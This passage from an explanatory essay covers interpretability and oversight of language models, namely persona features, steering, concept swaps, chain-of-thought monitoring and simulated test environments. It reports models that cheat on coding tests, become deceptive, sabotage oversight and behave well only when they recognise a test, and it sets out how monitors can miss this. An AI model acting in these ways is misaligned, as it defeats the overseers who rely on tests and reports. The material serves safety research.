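The study also suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. Strengthening the toxic persona in the original model made it better at predicting the incorrect advice in all the bad datasets. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's prediction errors by strengthening a persona it already has, and that persona also affects its answers on other subjects.

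Two papers from 2026 support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

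*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether such features only describe misbehaviour after the fact. It extracts the persona directions before any narrow training, then compares their causal effect with that of random directions. This control is needed because disturbing the activations in any direction might change behaviour.

### What closure requires of a control variable

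A causally closed macroscale leaves out no detail that affects its own future. Similarly, setting a high-level variable is enough to control a behaviour only if the details it leaves unset don't affect that behaviour.

The persona features meet this condition for some behaviours at best. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors. Strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. These invented figures illustrate the consequence:

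| Toxic persona | Sarcasm | Answers with illegal advice | Answers with false statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 1% | 2% |
| Weak | Strong | 1% | 30% |
| Strong | Weak | 40% | 2% |
| Strong | Strong | 40% | 30% |

A developer who sets the toxic persona to "weak" gets a 1% rate of illegal advice whatever the level of sarcasm. But the rate of false statements could be 2% or 30%, depending on the sarcasm level, so the intervention's effect on false statements is as ambiguous as the effect of setting someone's total cholesterol. The real models are more complicated than this table, and Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of them.

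Different internal states can also produce a low misalignment score. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice, which brought its score down to 0.5% after 35 steps. But its toxic persona never returned to its original level, and it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. Developers who looked only at the score could have missed both differences.

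The toxic persona feature can be a useful early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training data was incorrect, the feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems also scored 0%, but the feature was more active, and the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

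Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They could shortlist the main persona features from the training data alone, but they needed the test prompts to show that the features caused misalignment. A set of 44 prompts is also far too small to reveal rare failures, since finding an error that occurs in a fraction p of cases takes about 1/p tests.

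### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can also change a model's behavior by telling it what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, both small by 2026 standards. The aim was to make the models include each concept from lists of 500, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to ordinary instructions.

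Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one of them counts heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. The benchmark also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

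| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages, as in persona vectors | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Prompting was the best method for steering, and its lead was larger in the larger model. The linear probe, which learns a direction that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, was among the best at detection but close to useless for steering. Researchers moved from probes to interchange interventions for the same reason, that information which can be read from a model's activations does not necessarily affect its output.

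With every method, stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem, which is why they capped incoherent answers at 10%.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with a supervised method and steered the model nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA reference. In the original comparison, though, LoRA scored well below prompting.

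These results make prompting the better default for adding a topic to an answer, but they are less informative about safety. A jailbreak can override a prompt, and the benchmark doesn't compare how well the methods resist jailbreaks. Refraining from deception is also not much like mentioning a bridge, because a model could seem honest while deceiving people in ways the judge misses.

### Swapping one concept for another

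Steering with a trait pushes the whole answer in one direction. A more precise test is to change one concept that the model's activations represent and predict exactly how the answer should change. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

For each word in a model's vocabulary, researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. To swap two concepts, they exchanged the amounts of activation along the two words' directions and left everything else unchanged. In one test, they prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model normally outputs 8, and "spider" shows up in its activations although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.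 After they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model output 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Another experiment tested whether one swap would work for many questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. Country swaps worked best and number swaps worst. These results are strong evidence that the concepts can be causes, but a control method that fails this often is not reliable enough to prevent serious harm.

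Swaps also have no effect on some behaviours that seem to depend on the same concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
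| Say whether a passage with one French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was present in the activations during all four tasks, but it affected the answer only in the first two. The model must be using other information about the language to continue the passage. Similarly, changing the model's internal count of the characters in a line changed the count it reported, but not where it broke the line.

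A developer who hopes to control a model by finding the right concept might find a direction for "harmful" and confirm that it determines what the model says about a request. But the decision to comply could depend on different activations. Changing the "harmful" direction would then alter what the model says about the request without affecting whether it complies.

Only a small part of the activations has much effect on these reports. Gurnee and colleagues separated a model's representation of a concept into its word directions and everything else, and the word directions made up only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping just the word directions put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped instead. An account of what the model reports can therefore leave out most of the detail, though an account of what it does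 may need it.

Removing word directions harms some abilities much more than others. The researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the multi-step questions right, and it translated and summarised worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the intervention was harmless.

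They also used these representations to improve behaviour through training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its activations, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. This is better evidence than a change in behaviour alone because it shows that the improvement depended on the variables the training was meant to affect.

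### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also use a high-level variable to monitor a model without trying to control it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues asked whether variables that cause correct answers on familiar prompts can reveal when a model will be wrong on unfamiliar ones. They worked mostly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

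In one of their tasks, a model must judge whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier researchers had found that models solve it with two intermediate variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The unfamiliar prompts used a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. Suppose the new prompt asks whether ₺5 is between ₺3 and ₺8, and a familiar prompt asks whether $4 is between $6 and $9. The familiar answer is no, because the price is below the lower limit. Now copy the activations for "above the lower limit" from the new run into the familiar one. If the model computed that variable properly for the lira prompt, the familiar answer should change to yes. The method repeats this with many familiar prompts and averages the results:

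P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

Here V is the variable, Y is the answer and B is everything else in the activations. A high result means that V leads to the expected answer across many values of B, so the method directly tests whether the omitted detail matters.

The researchers compared it with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one:

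| Method | Familiar prompts | Prompts with a lira sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe did best of the three on familiar prompts but lost most of its advantage over chance when the currency changed. It had presumably learned signs of correctness that the model did not use to reach its answers. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar prompt, counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

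The advantage depends on knowing how the model solves the task. On an exam covering subjects from law to algebra, the questions shared only their multiple-choice format, and on familiar questions the method did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers affected the answer strongly but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to make an error.

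The experiments test predictions of whether an answer is correct, and correctness is easier to define than deception. To apply the method to deception, researchers would first need a high-level model of how an AI produces honest answers, and a set of answers they knew to be honest.

### Written reasoning as a cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a high-level description in plain English. Overseers can use this description to control the model only if it helps cause the answer. A model could reach its answer in some other way and write a plausible account that has no effect on the answer.

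Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. Suppose a model is calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and writes that 4 + 17 is 21, and a researcher changes the 21 to 22. If the final answer changes from 49 to 51, the written step was a cause of it. If the answer stays at 49, either the model did not use the written step or it corrected the mistake. A better edit would change something the model can't work out again from the question, such as an arbitrary choice it made earlier.

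The first explanation is plausible for simple problems. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 this sum without letting it write any steps, and it answered correctly, so it didn't need them. The values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its activations in the order the calculation requires.

Written reasoning seems to matter more when the model's internal computation is damaged. With its strongest word directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think the model uses the written text to store intermediate results that it would otherwise keep in its activations. The evidence that written reasoning can cause answers is indirect, because the researchers did not edit the reasoning itself. It also doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, or that models rely on it when their internal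 computation is intact.

A model's written reasoning can still expose problems. Some of OpenAI's models, after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice, wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona or named a well-known jailbreak character. But Gurnee and colleagues found signs of manipulation and panic in a model's activations when its output mentioned neither. As of 2026, overseers have good reason to investigate when a model writes an explicit plan to misbehave, but they cannot take the lack of such a plan as evidence that the model is safe.

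### What a test world may leave out

Developers often test AI agents in simulated environments before releasing them. A simulation has to leave out nearly everything about the real world, so developers again have to decide which details matter, this time about the environment rather than the model. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) is named after the philosophical idea of a brain in a vat that receives false signals from a computer and can't tell that its world isn't real.

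An agent affects the world only through its actions and learns about it only through what it observes. Two worlds that produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does, are therefore indistinguishable to it, however intelligent it is. A simulated world for a simple robot needs neither quantum physics nor places the robot can't reach. It only needs a state that contains everything relevant to the next outcome:

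P(outcome | all past states, actions and outcomes, and the present state and action) = P(outcome | present state and action)

This resembles causal closure, except that it has to hold for every sequence of actions. Suppose an account locks after three wrong passwords. The next wrong guess produces the same error message whether the agent has made no wrong guesses or one, so a designer who looked only one step ahead might merge these two states. But two wrong guesses from here would lock the account only if the agent had already made one, so the simulation has to keep count. It can leave out which wrong passwords the agent tried, as long as nothing the agent can later observe depends on them.

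Rosas and colleagues show that no single kind of simulation is best for every purpose. The most compact simulations can use "quasi-probabilities", which may be negative and make the simulation's states hard to interpret. Another kind keeps exactly the distinctions an agent could learn from its own history, which helps researchers study what the agent might represent. A third kind can run backwards from a bad outcome to the point where that outcome became likely, but may need more memory.

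A perfect simulation in this sense could still be a poor safety test. Suppose an agent can send emails but never sees the replies. A simulation that discards every email would look the same to the agent as the real world, but it would not record whether any email harmed someone. Developers therefore have to simulate the consequences they care about, even those the agent could never observe.

Real test environments are also much less faithful than the theory requires, and an agent may behave well only because it recognises a test. In alignment evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared in the original test. For such a model, a test world must preserve how real the situation seems, and developers can check whether this affects the model's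 behaviour by repeating the test with those representations removed.
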